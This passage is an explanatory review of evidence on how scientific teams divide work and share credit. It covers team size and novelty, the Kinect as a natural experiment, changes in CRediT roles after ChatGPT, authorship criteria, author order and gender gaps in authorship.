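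The survey can't establish that any of these arrangements caused the higher productivity. Junior members' planning was associated with significantly more citations only at highly ranked universities, which suggests that professors delegate planning when they have people who can do it. The publications date from 2007 to 2011, so many appeared before the professors described their laboratories in mid-2010. A laboratory's earlier success might have given the professor the freedom to stay at the bench. Because "staff" included professors and junior researchers but not doctoral students, a laboratory with many students could look more productive per person than it was.

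### Novel papers and highly cited papers

In *The bureaucratization of science*, Walsh and Lee (2015) used a survey of research projects to show that larger groups tend to be more bureaucratic, with more division of labor, standard procedures and layers of authority. Each additional member makes less difference than the one before, and for some of these features, the effect of size also depends on how interdependent the work in a field is. These findings don't show whether the extra structure improves research or only keeps large groups functioning.

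In *Creativity in scientific teams*, Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) examined the common worry that bureaucracy stifles new ideas. They surveyed American researchers about the projects behind particular papers published between 2001 and 2006, and analyzed 1,493 projects at universities and hospitals. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 5, how far the project had "a strict division of labor", with each person responsible for a specific part, and how far the team had outsourced parts of the work to other groups. The sum of the two ratings, which Lee and colleagues call task variety, averaged 4.5 out of 10.

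They measured the novelty of each paper by how unusual its references were. Every pair of references in a paper also makes a pair of journals. For journals i and j, the commonness of the pair in a given year is

commonness = (N(i,j) × N) / (N(i) × N(j)).

N(i,j) is the number of times the two journals appeared as a pair across all papers that year, N(i) and N(j) are the numbers of pairs that included each journal, and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose there were a million pairs, of which 10,000 included a chemistry journal and 5,000 an economics journal. If authors paired journals at random, the two would appear together about 50 times. If they actually appeared together five times, their commonness is 5/50, or 0.1. Lee and colleagues ranked all the pairs in a paper by commonness and based its novelty score on the value one-tenth of the way up from the rarest pair, so the score reflects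 the paper's more unusual combinations.

Projects with a stricter division of labor or more outsourcing produced more novel papers, even after Lee and colleagues accounted for the number of authors and the variety of their fields. The gains shrank as task variety increased. Novelty also rose with team size up to about seven authors, then fell. Large teams seem to owe most of their extra novelty to their mix of people. When Lee and colleagues added field and task variety to the analysis, the coefficient on team size fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Field variety accounted for most of the drop, and adding task variety alone did not reduce the coefficient significantly.

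Lee and colleagues counted a paper as having high impact if it was among the 1% most cited in its field and year. More novel papers were more likely to reach this level, but task variety was not directly related to it. The chance of a highly cited paper also rose with team size, even among equally novel papers, and did not peak at seven authors as novelty did.

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger teams know more people, give more talks and have more members who may later cite the paper. Citations would then partly measure how many people the authors can reach, which is another reason to compare teams of the same size, as Haeussler and Sauermann did.

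Divided labor went with more novelty in one study and slightly fewer citations in the other. Both results can be true, because a paper can draw on an unusual mix of sources without attracting many readers. The studies also measured division differently. Someone who takes sole charge of one part of a project might design, run and analyze that part. A respondent to the survey could call this a strict division of labor, while a contribution statement would list the same person as a generalist.

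A paper can also score as novel without containing many new ideas, because a chemist and an economist who each cite the journals they know will produce an unusual mix of references. Cause and effect could be reversed too, since someone with an unusual idea may recruit specialists to carry it out. To check this, Lee and colleagues excluded projects that had gone largely as planned, since their teams were the most likely to have been chosen to fit the result. The main results were similar, though the evidence for diminishing returns was no longer statistically significant. This makes the reverse explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a team recruited for an unusual plan may still be unusual after the plan changes.

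### What random assignment has tested

In a 2018 review, Cummings found no published study of science teams with strong causal evidence on the effects of team size. There were no randomized trials, and most of the large studies sampled published papers, so they left out every team that failed to get funding, fell apart or never finished a paper. If a strict division of labor often makes projects collapse, these studies would miss most of the harm.

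The size of a successful team can be misleading. In one of Cummings's examples, a team of five loses two members and gains two before it gets its grant, then does so again before it publishes. Nine people have worked on the project, but the paper has five authors. A team's large size can also be a result of its success rather than a cause, if teams that are doing well attract new members.

One large experiment has since used random assignment, although it studied product design instead of science. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) assigned 872 adults to 218 teams of four. The participants' training ranged from computer science and business to law and nursing. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product, and a panel of senior executives scored the designs. Because assignment was random, the results can't be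 explained by the best people choosing a particular kind of team.

Boudreau and Kaushik found that teams with an intermediate mix of backgrounds did better than very uniform or very mixed ones. The best teams had two members from one relevant field and two from another, such as two designers and two engineers. Members from a field had a detectable benefit only when there were at least two of them. The researchers think these pairs helped teams coordinate and get started quickly. They estimate that such subgroups explained about 13% of the variation in the teams' results, while diversity itself explained less than 2%.

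Boudreau and Kaushik's experiment provides good causal evidence about whom to put on a team, but little about how the team should divide its work. They randomized people's fields and let the teams organize themselves, so two designers and two engineers might have split the project or done all of it together. The task also differed from much scientific research, because three weeks is too short for a long series of failed experiments and a product design, unlike a research finding, doesn't have to be true.

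A direct test would give similar teams the same research project, with some teams sharing every activity and others assigning each activity to one person. It would also have to follow the teams that never published. Until someone runs such a trial, the closest substitute is probably to study an outside event, such as the arrival of a new tool, that changes how some teams work but not others.

### More papers per person, but not more output

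If dividing labor makes researchers more efficient, each person should produce more as teams grow, until the effort of coordinating outweighs the gains. Leibel examined output per person among early-career researchers, most of whom now work in larger teams than their predecessors did. The main analysis compares the first ten years of publishing for people who started at different times.

Leibel divided one unit of credit for each paper among its authors. The method assumes that authors appear in order of how much they contributed, and treats every division of the credit that fits this order as equally likely. On average, the author in position i of n then receives

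share = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

With four authors, the shares are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Leibel instead gave the second-largest share to the last author, since last authors usually contribute more than those in the middle. A researcher's fractional output is the sum of their shares. For example, someone who was first author on two four-author papers has an output of 1.04, slightly more than the 1.02 of someone who was first author on three eight-author papers.

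The table compares researchers who first published between 1996 and 1999 with those who started between 2011 and 2014.

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Fractional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
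| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The increases in papers and authors were statistically significant in every field, but fractional output changed significantly only in chemistry, where it rose, and the life sciences, where it fell. Leibel then repeated the analysis with another database, another way of sharing credit among middle authors, and stricter or looser rules for including people. The increase in chemistry disappeared, but the decline in the life sciences remained. The evidence of falling output was even stronger when the analysis included people who had published for only five years.

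Researchers now appear on more papers, but their fractional output has not clearly risen as teams have grown. It is harder to tell whether each person does more research, because this measure counts every paper as one unit, however much it contains. Leibel cites evidence that life science papers from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. If the average paper now contained 20% more useful research, flat fractional output would mean that each researcher was producing 20% more. But some of the extra material may have been added only to satisfy reviewers.

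The comparison also can't isolate the effect of dividing labor. Leibel knew the number and order of each paper's authors but not what they did, so the shares are assumptions about contributions rather than measurements, and may not match the credit that colleagues give. Much else changed between the 1990s and the 2010s, including competition for permanent jobs. If dividing labor did make researchers more efficient, larger teams may have spent the time they saved on coordination, or on doing more for each paper. Telling these possibilities apart would require records of the hours people spend on a paper, which publication databases don't contain.

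## How new tools change the split of work

A new research tool can serve as a natural experiment if it arrives suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how scientists organize their teams. Differences in funding or ambition are then less likely to explain why teams changed. The evidence is strongest when the tool affects only some researchers, because the others show how teams would probably have changed without it.

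### When motion sensing became cheap

Microsoft launched the Kinect in November 2010 as a motion-sensing accessory for its Xbox 360 game console. Hackers soon released free software that let other devices use it. Until then, researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had to write complex algorithms to collect and analyze camera output, as Furman and Teodoridis explain in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* (2020). The Kinect did much of this automatically. One researcher told them that people could now get motion data in most indoor scenes "without worrying about how it is obtained".

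Teodoridis (2017) used the hack to study who joins research teams in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*. The steep fall in cost reduced the need for specialists in motion sensing and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. These outsiders joined by working with generalists, researchers with broad knowledge. "Specialist" and "generalist" here refer to the fields researchers know, not the activities they perform.

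This fits the theory that teams can divide work more easily when they can pass on a result without the skill behind it. The Kinect packaged part of a motion-sensing expert's skill in a device. A hospital researcher studying how patients move would no longer need that expert, but might still need someone who had heard of the device and could see a use for it. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, tested whether breadth helps by comparing researchers of similar ability whose earlier work differed in diversity. *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021) reports that those with more diverse publications were three times as likely to use the new technology.

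The sudden arrival of the Kinect also let Furman and Teodoridis study researchers' output with a difference-in-differences comparison. This method takes the change among people affected by an event and subtracts the change among similar people who were not affected. For example, if affected researchers went from 2.0 to 2.6 papers a year while the others went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 papers a year. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

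Furman and Teodoridis found that after the Kinect arrived, researchers published more, on topics that were more varied and further from their earlier work. The effects were larger for people who had never published on motion sensing, but people who had published on it also gained, especially those who had concentrated on it most. One of these specialists adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumors. So even if other teams needed motion-sensing specialists less, the specialists still had plenty of work. But academics can usually choose new projects, and a technician whose whole job was to process motion data might have fared worse.

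The Kinect replaced one skill in a few technical fields. These studies are about which experts joined teams and what researchers published, and they don't show whether each team member then performed more or fewer activities.

### Why language models might narrow people's roles

Language models can help with reading, coding, analysis and writing, so they could affect nearly every part of a project. Stefano Bianchini and Georgiana-Ioana Coroama argue in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* that this should lead teams to put fewer people on each task and give each person fewer tasks.

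Their argument begins with a single task. Several people may work on a paper's text because one knows the subject, another knows the methods and a third writes good English. If a language model supplies some of the missing knowledge or fluency, an additional writer adds less. Let n be the number of people on the task and C the help that a model gives each of them. The team chooses the n that maximizes

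f(n, C) − Γ(n, C),

where f is the value of the work and Γ is the cost of coordinating the people who do it. Bianchini and Coroama assume that an extra person adds less to f when C is larger.

In the made-up example below, each additional writer costs 4 units of coordination.

| Additional writer | Value added without a model | Value added with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
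| Fourth | 3 | 1 |

Three writers are worth having without a model, but only two are with one. If the model also reduced the effort of coordination from 4 to 2, a third writer would be worth adding again. The prediction of smaller teams therefore holds only if models reduce the value of extra people by more than they reduce the effort of working with them.

Even so, more people may be able to do each task. A biologist who could never write code may now manage it with a model's help, but if her team already has a programmer, her new ability doesn't mean it needs a second.

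People don't necessarily specialize when fewer of them work on each task. A team of four could assign only one person to each task and still have the same person do most of them. Bianchini and Coroama therefore add an argument about task separability, or how easily different people can do connected tasks. Researchers often stay involved in a task because someone needs a small piece of their knowledge. The person who designed a study might help with the analysis only to explain why the team chose a certain variable, and the analyst might help with the writing only to interpret one odd result. A language model could supply some of this knowledge. It could also make work easier to hand over by documenting code, summarizing the choices behind an analysis or turning technical output into plain text. The designer and the analyst could then each keep to their own part.

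Language models make coordination easier, which in Becker and Murphy's theory leads people to specialize more. But they also reduce the learning time that dividing work saves, so Babbage's argument about apprentices suggests that people will specialize less. If language models make it much easier to learn statistics but only slightly easier to explain an analysis to a colleague, one person might sensibly do both the experiments and the statistics. Whether they lead to more specialization thus depends on whether they reduce coordination effort more than learning time, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

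### What changed after ChatGPT

Bianchini and Coroama tested their predictions on 117,211 PLOS ONE papers from 2018 to 2025. They grouped the 14 CRediT roles into six tasks, such as "ideation" (conceptualization and methodology) and "execution" (formal analysis, investigation, validation and visualization). They took the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the turning point and estimated how each year differed from 2022 among papers in the same field, holding constant the number of authors and countries and the authors' average experience. They also drew a straight line through the estimates for 2018 to 2021, extended it to 2025, and tested whether the later years departed from it.

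Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team that took part in ideation fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share that took part in writing fell by 2.7 points. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 points means one fewer person in about every four papers. The average author performed about 0.08 fewer of the six tasks. The overlap between coauthors, which fell by 0.018, is the number of tasks that both people perform divided by the number that at least one of them performs. For example, if one author does ideation, writing and coordination and another does execution and writing, they share one task out of four, so their overlap is 0.25.

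These changes are small and depend heavily on the starting point. The table shows the change since 2022 alongside two comparisons of 2018–2019 with 2024–2025, which leave out the pandemic years and ChatGPT's first year. The adjusted changes hold fields and team characteristics constant.

| Measure | Average, 2018–2019 | Average, 2024–2025 | Adjusted change between them | Adjusted change, 2022 to 2025 |
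|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in ideation | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Share in data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | +1.8 points | About 0 |
| Share in execution | 67.7% | 65.7% | −2.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Share in writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | +0.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Share in coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −0.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Tasks per author | 3.22 | 3.21 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
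| Overlap between coauthors | 0.520 | 0.518 | −0.003 | −0.018 |

Authors performed almost exactly as many tasks in 2024–2025 as in 2018–2019, partly because the average team shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 members and people in smaller teams usually do more. After Bianchini and Coroama adjusted for team size, tasks per author fell between the two periods, but only about half as much as from 2022 to 2025. Tasks per author had risen before 2022, so a good part of the later fall reversed that rise.

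The finding that fewer people write depends entirely on using 2022 as the baseline and on the rising trend before it, since a larger share of each team wrote in 2024–2025 than in 2018–2019. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that participation in writing had been rising because translation software helped people who were not native English speakers. If so, language models might have reversed the trend by doing more of the writing. But many papers published in 2021 and 2022 came from work done during the pandemic, when teams may have organized themselves unusually, so the fall could be a return to normal. A straight-line forecast is also doubtful because the share was already near 80% and couldn't rise forever.

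The drop in ideation is the firmest result. Participation in ideation was about flat from 2018 to 2022 and then fell, so the decline is similar whether measured from 2018 or 2022. But more than half of the decline in execution seems to have happened before 2022.

Oddly, the clearest change is in ideation. Bianchini and Coroama expected larger effects on data analysis, coding and writing. They cite OpenAI figures for June and July 2026, in which generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 7% of research-related ChatGPT requests, compared with more than 30% for writing and communication. Even a few requests could replace a coauthor's advice, and some of the reading scientists do with ChatGPT probably leads to ideas. But participation in data and coding, which stopped growing after 2022, was back at about its 2022 level by 2025, even though language models are particularly useful for code.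 The pattern across tasks therefore does little to confirm the theory.

The results also vary between fields. Bianchini and Coroama tested eight outcomes in each of 21 fields, and 33 of the 168 combinations departed significantly from their earlier trend. Chance alone would produce about eight such departures, or perhaps 15 because they tested most outcomes in two ways. Medicine, which supplied 37% of the papers, accounted for eight of the 33, and economics for six. In computer science, the closest of these fields to AI alignment, only ideation and coordination departed significantly.

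### New teams and established ones

Bianchini and Coroama expected teams with settled habits to change less, because members would have to renegotiate who does what and who gets credit. They called a team established if exactly the same authors had published together before, and newly formed otherwise. By this definition, three people who have written ten papers together count as a newly formed team when they add a student. About 87% of the papers came from newly formed teams.

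The split of work changed noticeably only in new teams. By 2025, the share of a new team's members who took part in writing was 3.0 percentage points below its 2022 level, the share who took part in ideation was 2.7 points below, and each author performed about 0.09 fewer tasks on average. In established teams, neither participation in any task nor the number of tasks per author differed significantly from its earlier trend.

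Established teams published only about 15,000 of the papers, so a small change among them would be harder to detect. But a direct comparison suggests that the two kinds of team did differ. Between 2018–2019 and 2024–2025, participation in ideation fell by 2.2 points more in new teams than in established ones, and participation in execution fell by 3.3 points more. This comparison also avoids the problem of the 2022 baseline.

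Habit is a less certain explanation for the difference. If habit explained it, new teams whose members had mostly worked together before should have changed less than teams of strangers. Bianchini and Coroama divided new teams into three groups by the share of members who had previously collaborated with each other, excluding teams where that share was 75% or more. Participation in writing and the overlap between coauthors fell below their earlier trends in all three groups, with no steady pattern from the least to the most familiar. Ideation and tasks per author did not depart significantly from their trends in any group.

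Perhaps any change in membership makes people reconsider who does what, even when most of them know each other. Bianchini and Coroama favor a similar explanation. Following the same teams over time would be a better test, but only 213 sets of authors had published in PLOS ONE both before and after the change.

### A second study of mostly the same papers

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, by Xiang Zheng and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, appears to confirm the shift. They kept all 14 CRediT roles separate and found that, from 2022 to 2025, the average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 to 4.56 and the overlap between coauthors' roles fell from 0.379 to 0.357.

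Authors can have fewer roles either because a paper lists fewer kinds of work or because fewer people share each kind:

roles per author = roles listed on the paper × average share of the team in each role.

The average number of roles listed fell from 10.45 to 10.27. Based on the formula and the averages, the share of the team in each role fell from about 46% to 44%. If papers had kept listing 10.45 roles, the average number of roles per author would still have fallen to about 4.64, so reduced sharing of roles accounts for a little under two-thirds of the decline in roles per author. Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a regression that held field and journal constant.

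The finer categories also help with the baseline problem. Overlap was 0.371 in 2020, when most published papers still came from work done before the pandemic, and it had fallen well below that by 2025, so a return to normal after the pandemic would not by itself explain the drop. Bianchini and Coroama likewise found larger changes when they used all 14 roles. Much of the change may therefore be *within* their six broad tasks. If two people used to draft and edit together, and now one drafts and the other edits, both still count as writers in the six-task version.

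The two studies are far from independent, however. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 137,120 papers, 94% of them from PLOS journals over the same eight years, so many of the papers must be in both datasets. Anything peculiar to PLOS, such as a change in its authors' countries or in how they fill out the form, could affect both results. Bianchini and Coroama controlled for the number of countries on each paper but not for which countries they were.

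Some of the changes also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused them. Zheng and colleagues compared real pairs of roles with randomly reassigned ones, and the difference between them shrank by about a quarter between 2018 and 2025. This suggests that particular roles go together less predictably than they used to. The difference shrank faster after 2022, but it was already shrinking before then.

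Zheng and colleagues also studied the publication histories of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, and the share of papers with coauthors from different fields rose from 70% to 76%. Scientists may therefore be specializing more by activity and less by field. Cheaper technology similarly brought people into unfamiliar areas after the Kinect's release, but generalists then helped bring in specialists from outside. Since 2022, generalists have increasingly worked with other generalists and less with specialists.

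### No group without language models

The main weakness of both studies is the lack of an untreated group. After the Kinect's release, researchers could compare people whose work it affected with those whose work it didn't. Almost any scientist could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so there is no obvious set of teams to show what would have happened without it. Remote work, changes in funding and new customs about credit could all have altered contribution statements at around the same time. Bianchini and Coroama say they know of no other development that would fit the size, timing and pattern of the changes, but acknowledge they can't fully separate the effect of language models from everything else.

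Many papers published in 2023 came from teams that had designed their studies, and often submitted the results, before ChatGPT was released. Any effect of ChatGPT on how people plan projects together should therefore appear gradually, which makes it harder to distinguish from other slow changes.

Comparing papers by how much their authors used language models is difficult because AI-written text is hard to detect reliably. Bianchini and Coroama tried two detection methods, but both flagged papers from before the models were available. Zheng and colleagues instead estimated the fraction of AI-generated sentences in each paper from how often certain words appeared. They classified a fraction of at least 15% as high and one of 5% or less as low.

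Zheng and colleagues found that the overlap between coauthors' roles declined similarly in papers with more and less AI writing. If language models had caused the decline, it should have been concentrated in the papers with more AI writing. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it is not decisive, because a team could write every sentence itself and still use a model for all of its code. A difference between the groups would also have been hard to interpret, because scientists with more AI writing were already working across more fields before 2023.

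Contribution statements could also miss much of AI's effect on the split of work. Someone who once spent a month programming and now spends two days checking a model's code still gets credit for the software. Bianchini and Coroama propose rating AI involvement in each CRediT role, and they did so for their own paper. By their account, AI did much of the programming, data curation and figure preparation, but none of the supervision or fundraising. An ordinary contribution statement would credit Coroama with the software, data and figures without mentioning AI.

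The published results also don't show who stopped taking part in ideation. If they were mostly senior coauthors who used to offer a few comments, teams may have lost little. If they were students, they now get less of the conceptual practice that seems to help later careers. Zheng and colleagues found that roles overlapped less between coauthors at the same career stage, not only between those at different stages.

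## How credit follows roles

When coauthors share fewer tasks, it is harder to tell from the author list what each person did. A hiring committee can be fairly confident that someone on a two-author paper took part in most of the work, but someone on a ten-author paper may have designed the study or only spent a week preparing samples. Committees often judge people on such papers by the position of their names in the list.

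### Who counts as an author

Position helps only people who are on the list at all. Many medical journals take their rules for this from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. Contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data.
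2. Draft the paper, or comment critically on its intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that someone looks into any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets fewer than four belongs in the acknowledgments.

Suppose a technician spends eight months running 400 tissue samples through a sequencer for a study that a professor designed and a postdoc wrote up. She easily meets the first condition, but if nobody sends her the draft, she fails the second and third. ICMJE says that everyone who meets the first condition should have the chance to meet the others. If the postdoc sends her the draft and she points out that 30 samples came from a faulty batch, she can qualify. Her eight months of work therefore earn her only a line of thanks unless her colleagues offer her the chance to spend an afternoon reviewing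 the draft.

A surgeon who only supplied tissue would not meet the first ICMJE condition for authorship by reading the draft. People who only write can also fall short of authorship. The Deep Review, a paper that many people wrote together on GitHub, followed the ICMJE rules. According to *Open collaborative writing with Manubot*, its team acknowledged people who had supplied text but had not reviewed and approved the complete manuscript, instead of listing them as authors.

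A technician who can't check the statistics can still meet the fourth condition, because it only requires her to make sure that someone investigates a problem. ICMJE excludes chatbots as authors because they can't meet this condition, however much of the analysis they do. Authors should also have confidence in the integrity of their coauthors' work, which is harder for a specialist because the less two people's tasks overlap, the less basis either has for that confidence.

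The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls the ICMJE conditions "not always practical" and prefers a 2018 proposal by McNutt and colleagues, which PLOS adopted in May 2023. As Maddi and Teixeira da Silva read the proposal, a person who only collected data or wrote software can qualify as an author if they approve the final version and accept accountability. The surgeon would still not qualify. The technician would no longer have to comment on the draft, but someone would still have to send it to her for approval.

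### What a name's position reveals

*And the credit goes to …* points out that economists and political scientists usually list authors alphabetically, while psychologists order them by contribution. Alphabetical order does not indicate authors' roles. In biology and medicine, the order is more informative, but mainly about the first and last authors.

The transplant paper shows the value of the convention and its limits. Spierings, the first author, took part in all five activities. Goulmy, the last, helped conceive the study and write the paper, as a reader in medicine would expect. The order of the five authors between them is harder to interpret. Hendriks comes third with two activities, ahead of two colleagues with three each. Perhaps Hendriks put in more hours, or perhaps the team didn't choose the middle order carefully. The number of middle authors grows with the size of the team,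 from one on a three-author paper to eight on a ten-author paper.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contributorship in scientific collaborations*, compared positions across teams of different sizes with the formula

normalized position = (B − 1) / (N − 1),

where B is the author's place in the list and N the number of authors. The first author always scores 0 and the last 1, and Hendriks scores 2/6, or 0.33. In 105,192 PLOS articles, versatiles, who do some tasks alone and share others, were the most likely to be first authors, followed by team-players and then by specialists (here meaning people who do all their tasks alone). The link between position and role was weaker in larger teams.

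The specialists' low rate of first authorship doesn't mean they all get little credit, because some are laboratory heads, who usually want to be listed last.

Sauermann and Haeussler's *Authorship and contribution disclosures* (2017) tested how well readers could work out roles from author order in more than 12,000 articles. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports that author order and contribution statements often did not match. The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* adds that the risk of a wrong guess rose with team size.

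When author order doesn't match the contribution statements, the order may still be right, because it can carry information that the statements lack. The statements leave out effort and rarely record how much a contribution mattered to the project. Some teams give the prominent places to people who did the empirical work, and others to people who supplied the ideas. Sauermann and Haeussler suggest that the teams may be judging case by case which contribution was more important.

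In a survey of more than 6,000 corresponding authors, respondents found contribution statements helpful for learning which skills each person had brought, but still relied on author order to judge who had done the most and deserved the most credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than author order. One reason may be that the statements varied so much. Of ten prominent journals, only two offered a standard template, only one asked for levels of contribution, and one collected statements without routinely publishing them. Junior researchers cared more than senior ones about the statements and how teams wrote them.

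Specialists can be overlooked when committees count first and last authorships. A statistician who analyzes data for eight papers a year can build a clear record of skill in contribution statements and still have no first or last authorships. Scientists who never lead a paper tend to have short careers. A junior alignment researcher who runs experiments specified by several research leads could face the same problem.

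Teams sometimes mark two authors as equal contributors to reduce the ranking implied by author order. *Analysis of justification for author order and gender bias in author order* reports that the second-listed author still gets less credit, and that reference lists and automated profiles often omit the mark.

### How shared credit affects collaboration

How much an extra author costs the others depends on how employers and colleagues divide the credit. Nobody can observe this directly, but Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015) tried to infer it from the choices of 661 MIT faculty members over three decades. Gans and Murray (2016), in *Scientific Teamwork*, explain the method. They assumed that each author of a paper with n authors receives the share

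(1/n)^b

of its citations. If b is 1, the authors divide the credit equally and the shares sum to one. If b is 0, everyone gets full credit. They also assumed that scientists choose their mix of solo and joint work to get as many of these attributed citations as possible, minus the costs of collaborating. They then looked for the value of b that made the scientists' actual choices look most sensible.

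Suppose a scientist could spend the year on a solo paper that would get 20 citations, or on two four-author papers that would get 30 each. With b = 1, the joint papers are worth only 60/4 = 15 to her, so she should work alone. With b = ½, they are worth 60/2 = 30, so she should join the team. The two options are equal when b is about 0.79. If she joins, and chooses as the model assumes, b must be lower than that. If another scientist turns down a similar offer, b must be higher than the break-even value for that offer. The researchers couldn't see the papers that people decided against, so they inferred the trade-off from what each scientist published from year to year.

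With b = 1, which gives each of a paper's n authors 1/n of the credit, papers with more than three authors were on average not worth the time they took from other projects. The scientists kept writing them, so either they were making the same mistake for decades or they expected more than an equal share of the credit. The value that fit best was b = ½, which gives each author 1/√n.

| Authors | Share each if b = 1 | Share each if b = ½ | Sum of shares if b = ½ |
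|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 141% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 200% |
| 9 | 11% | 33% | 300% |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 400% |

This is weak evidence about how committees divide credit. People also join teams to use equipment, learn a method or work with friends, and the model would count all of these as a more generous share of credit. The model also assigns every author of a paper the same share, although readers treat first and middle authors differently.

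If the shares do sum to more than one, scientists have a reason to collaborate even when they produce less together. Suppose two people could each write a solo paper with 20 citations, or write one together with 32. The solo papers would get 40 citations in total. But with b = ½, each person would receive credit for 32 × 0.71, or about 23, from the joint paper, so both would prefer it. In a separate theoretical model, Gans and Murray concluded for this reason that the shares should not sum to more than one.

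Generous shares can help specialists, though. If a team of four adds a technician as a fifth author, equal division cuts everyone else's share by 20%, from 25% to 20%. With b = ½ the cut is only about 11%, so the others have less reason to leave her out, but also less reason to refuse authorship to a department head who contributed nothing.

Gans and Murray also modeled when a senior scientist should decide whether to make a junior scientist a coauthor. If a paper is good but not outstanding, outsiders can't tell whether the junior scientist did much of the work. But if the senior scientist grants coauthorship only after seeing a significant contribution, coauthorship becomes evidence of that contribution, and the junior scientist has a strong reason to work hard. In the model, no other arrangement could make either scientist better off without making the other worse off.

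ICMJE instead advises settling authorship when planning the work, if possible, and adjusting it later. Deciding late works only if the senior scientist can recognize what the junior scientist did and keeps the promise. In surveys and interviews by Ross and colleagues, researchers often described unclear rules that senior investigators applied according to personal preference.

### The gender gap in credit

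In the payroll records that Ross and colleagues studied, women were much less likely than men ever to become an author or inventor.

| Job | Women in this job | Men in this job | Women who became authors or inventors | Men who became authors or inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11% | 20% | 41% | 49% |
| Postdocs | 6% | 9% | 22% | 27% |
| Graduate students | 17% | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Research staff | 48% | 29% | 7% | 11% |
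| Undergraduates | 17% | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| **All** | **100%** | **100%** | **12%** | **21%** |

Almost half of the women were research staff, who rarely become authors whether they are women or men. If women had held the same jobs as men but kept their own rate of authorship in each job, about 16% would have become authors or inventors. The difference in jobs therefore accounts for a little under half of the nine-point gap, and women's lower rates within the same job account for the rest.

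That calculation ignores the fact that some teams publish far more than others. To account for this, Ross and colleagues paired each paper with everyone who had been on the team's payroll a year before it appeared, and checked which of them were authors. Only about 3% of these pairs were authorships, because most people had nothing to do with most of their team's papers. The 13% gap between men and women in authorship of articles comes from this comparison. Ross and colleagues did the same for patents and, with the same controls for job title, days worked and team, found that women were 58% less likely than men to be inventors on a given patent.

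The evidence for particular groups is weaker. The original article described the adjusted gap as statistically significant in every position except undergraduate and, for articles, in 9 of 13 fields. In *Author Correction*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2023) changed this to say only that a gap "remains" in those positions and fields.

Payroll records list people's jobs but not their tasks. Women more often perform the experiments, so if teams give less credit for experiments than for design, women will appear on fewer papers even if teams ignore gender when assigning credit. This would help explain the gender gap in authorship, but the gap would still be unfair because collecting data meets the ICMJE's first condition for authorship. In the survey, 49% of women and 39% of men said that others had underestimated their contribution.

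To compare people who did the same kind of work, Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano (2025), in *Dissecting the Gender Divide*, used the acknowledgments. They collected more than 20,000 authors and 60,000 acknowledged people from seven PLOS journals between 2016 and 2021. For each role, they calculated an authorship rate for women and another for men:

authorship rate = authors in the role / (authors + acknowledged people in the role).

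The authorship rate for a role is the share of people credited with that work who are authors rather than only thanked. If a paper has one male and one female author who analyzed data, and thanks one other man and two other women for doing so, the rate is 1/2 for men and 1/3 for women. Women had lower rates overall, especially for investigation and analysis.

The weak point is that the researchers inferred the acknowledged people's roles from keywords such as "help", "data" or "experiment" in the same sentence as a name. A woman thanked for help with one measurement would count as having done the same kind of work as an author who spent a year on the experiments. The gap could therefore reflect smaller contributions as well as less credit for equal ones.

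Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at pairs of collaborators in which one was highly cited and the other was not. The highly cited person was more likely to be an author, and this advantage was larger for women than for men. Status may matter more than gender within such pairs. But people become highly cited partly by being named on papers, so some of the difference in status may result from past credit.

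### Whether journals should require contribution statements

*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 848,841 publications used CRediT in 2024, or 22.5% of the articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database. Unlike PLOS, many publishers do not require it. Many also collect the roles only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, which makes it hard for a database to add up a person's roles across papers. Crossref, which maintains publication records for many publishers, announced in July 2024 that it planned to include CRediT roles in them.

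Mandatory contribution statements could help people who can't safely demand credit for themselves. *Ten Simple Rules for Protecting Research Integrity* calls for them partly because a researcher who reports a false author may risk a job or a career. If the journal asks everyone, no junior researcher has to raise the subject. But fear of those consequences can also affect what the statement says, so a requirement would probably do more to prevent carelessness than deliberate abuse.

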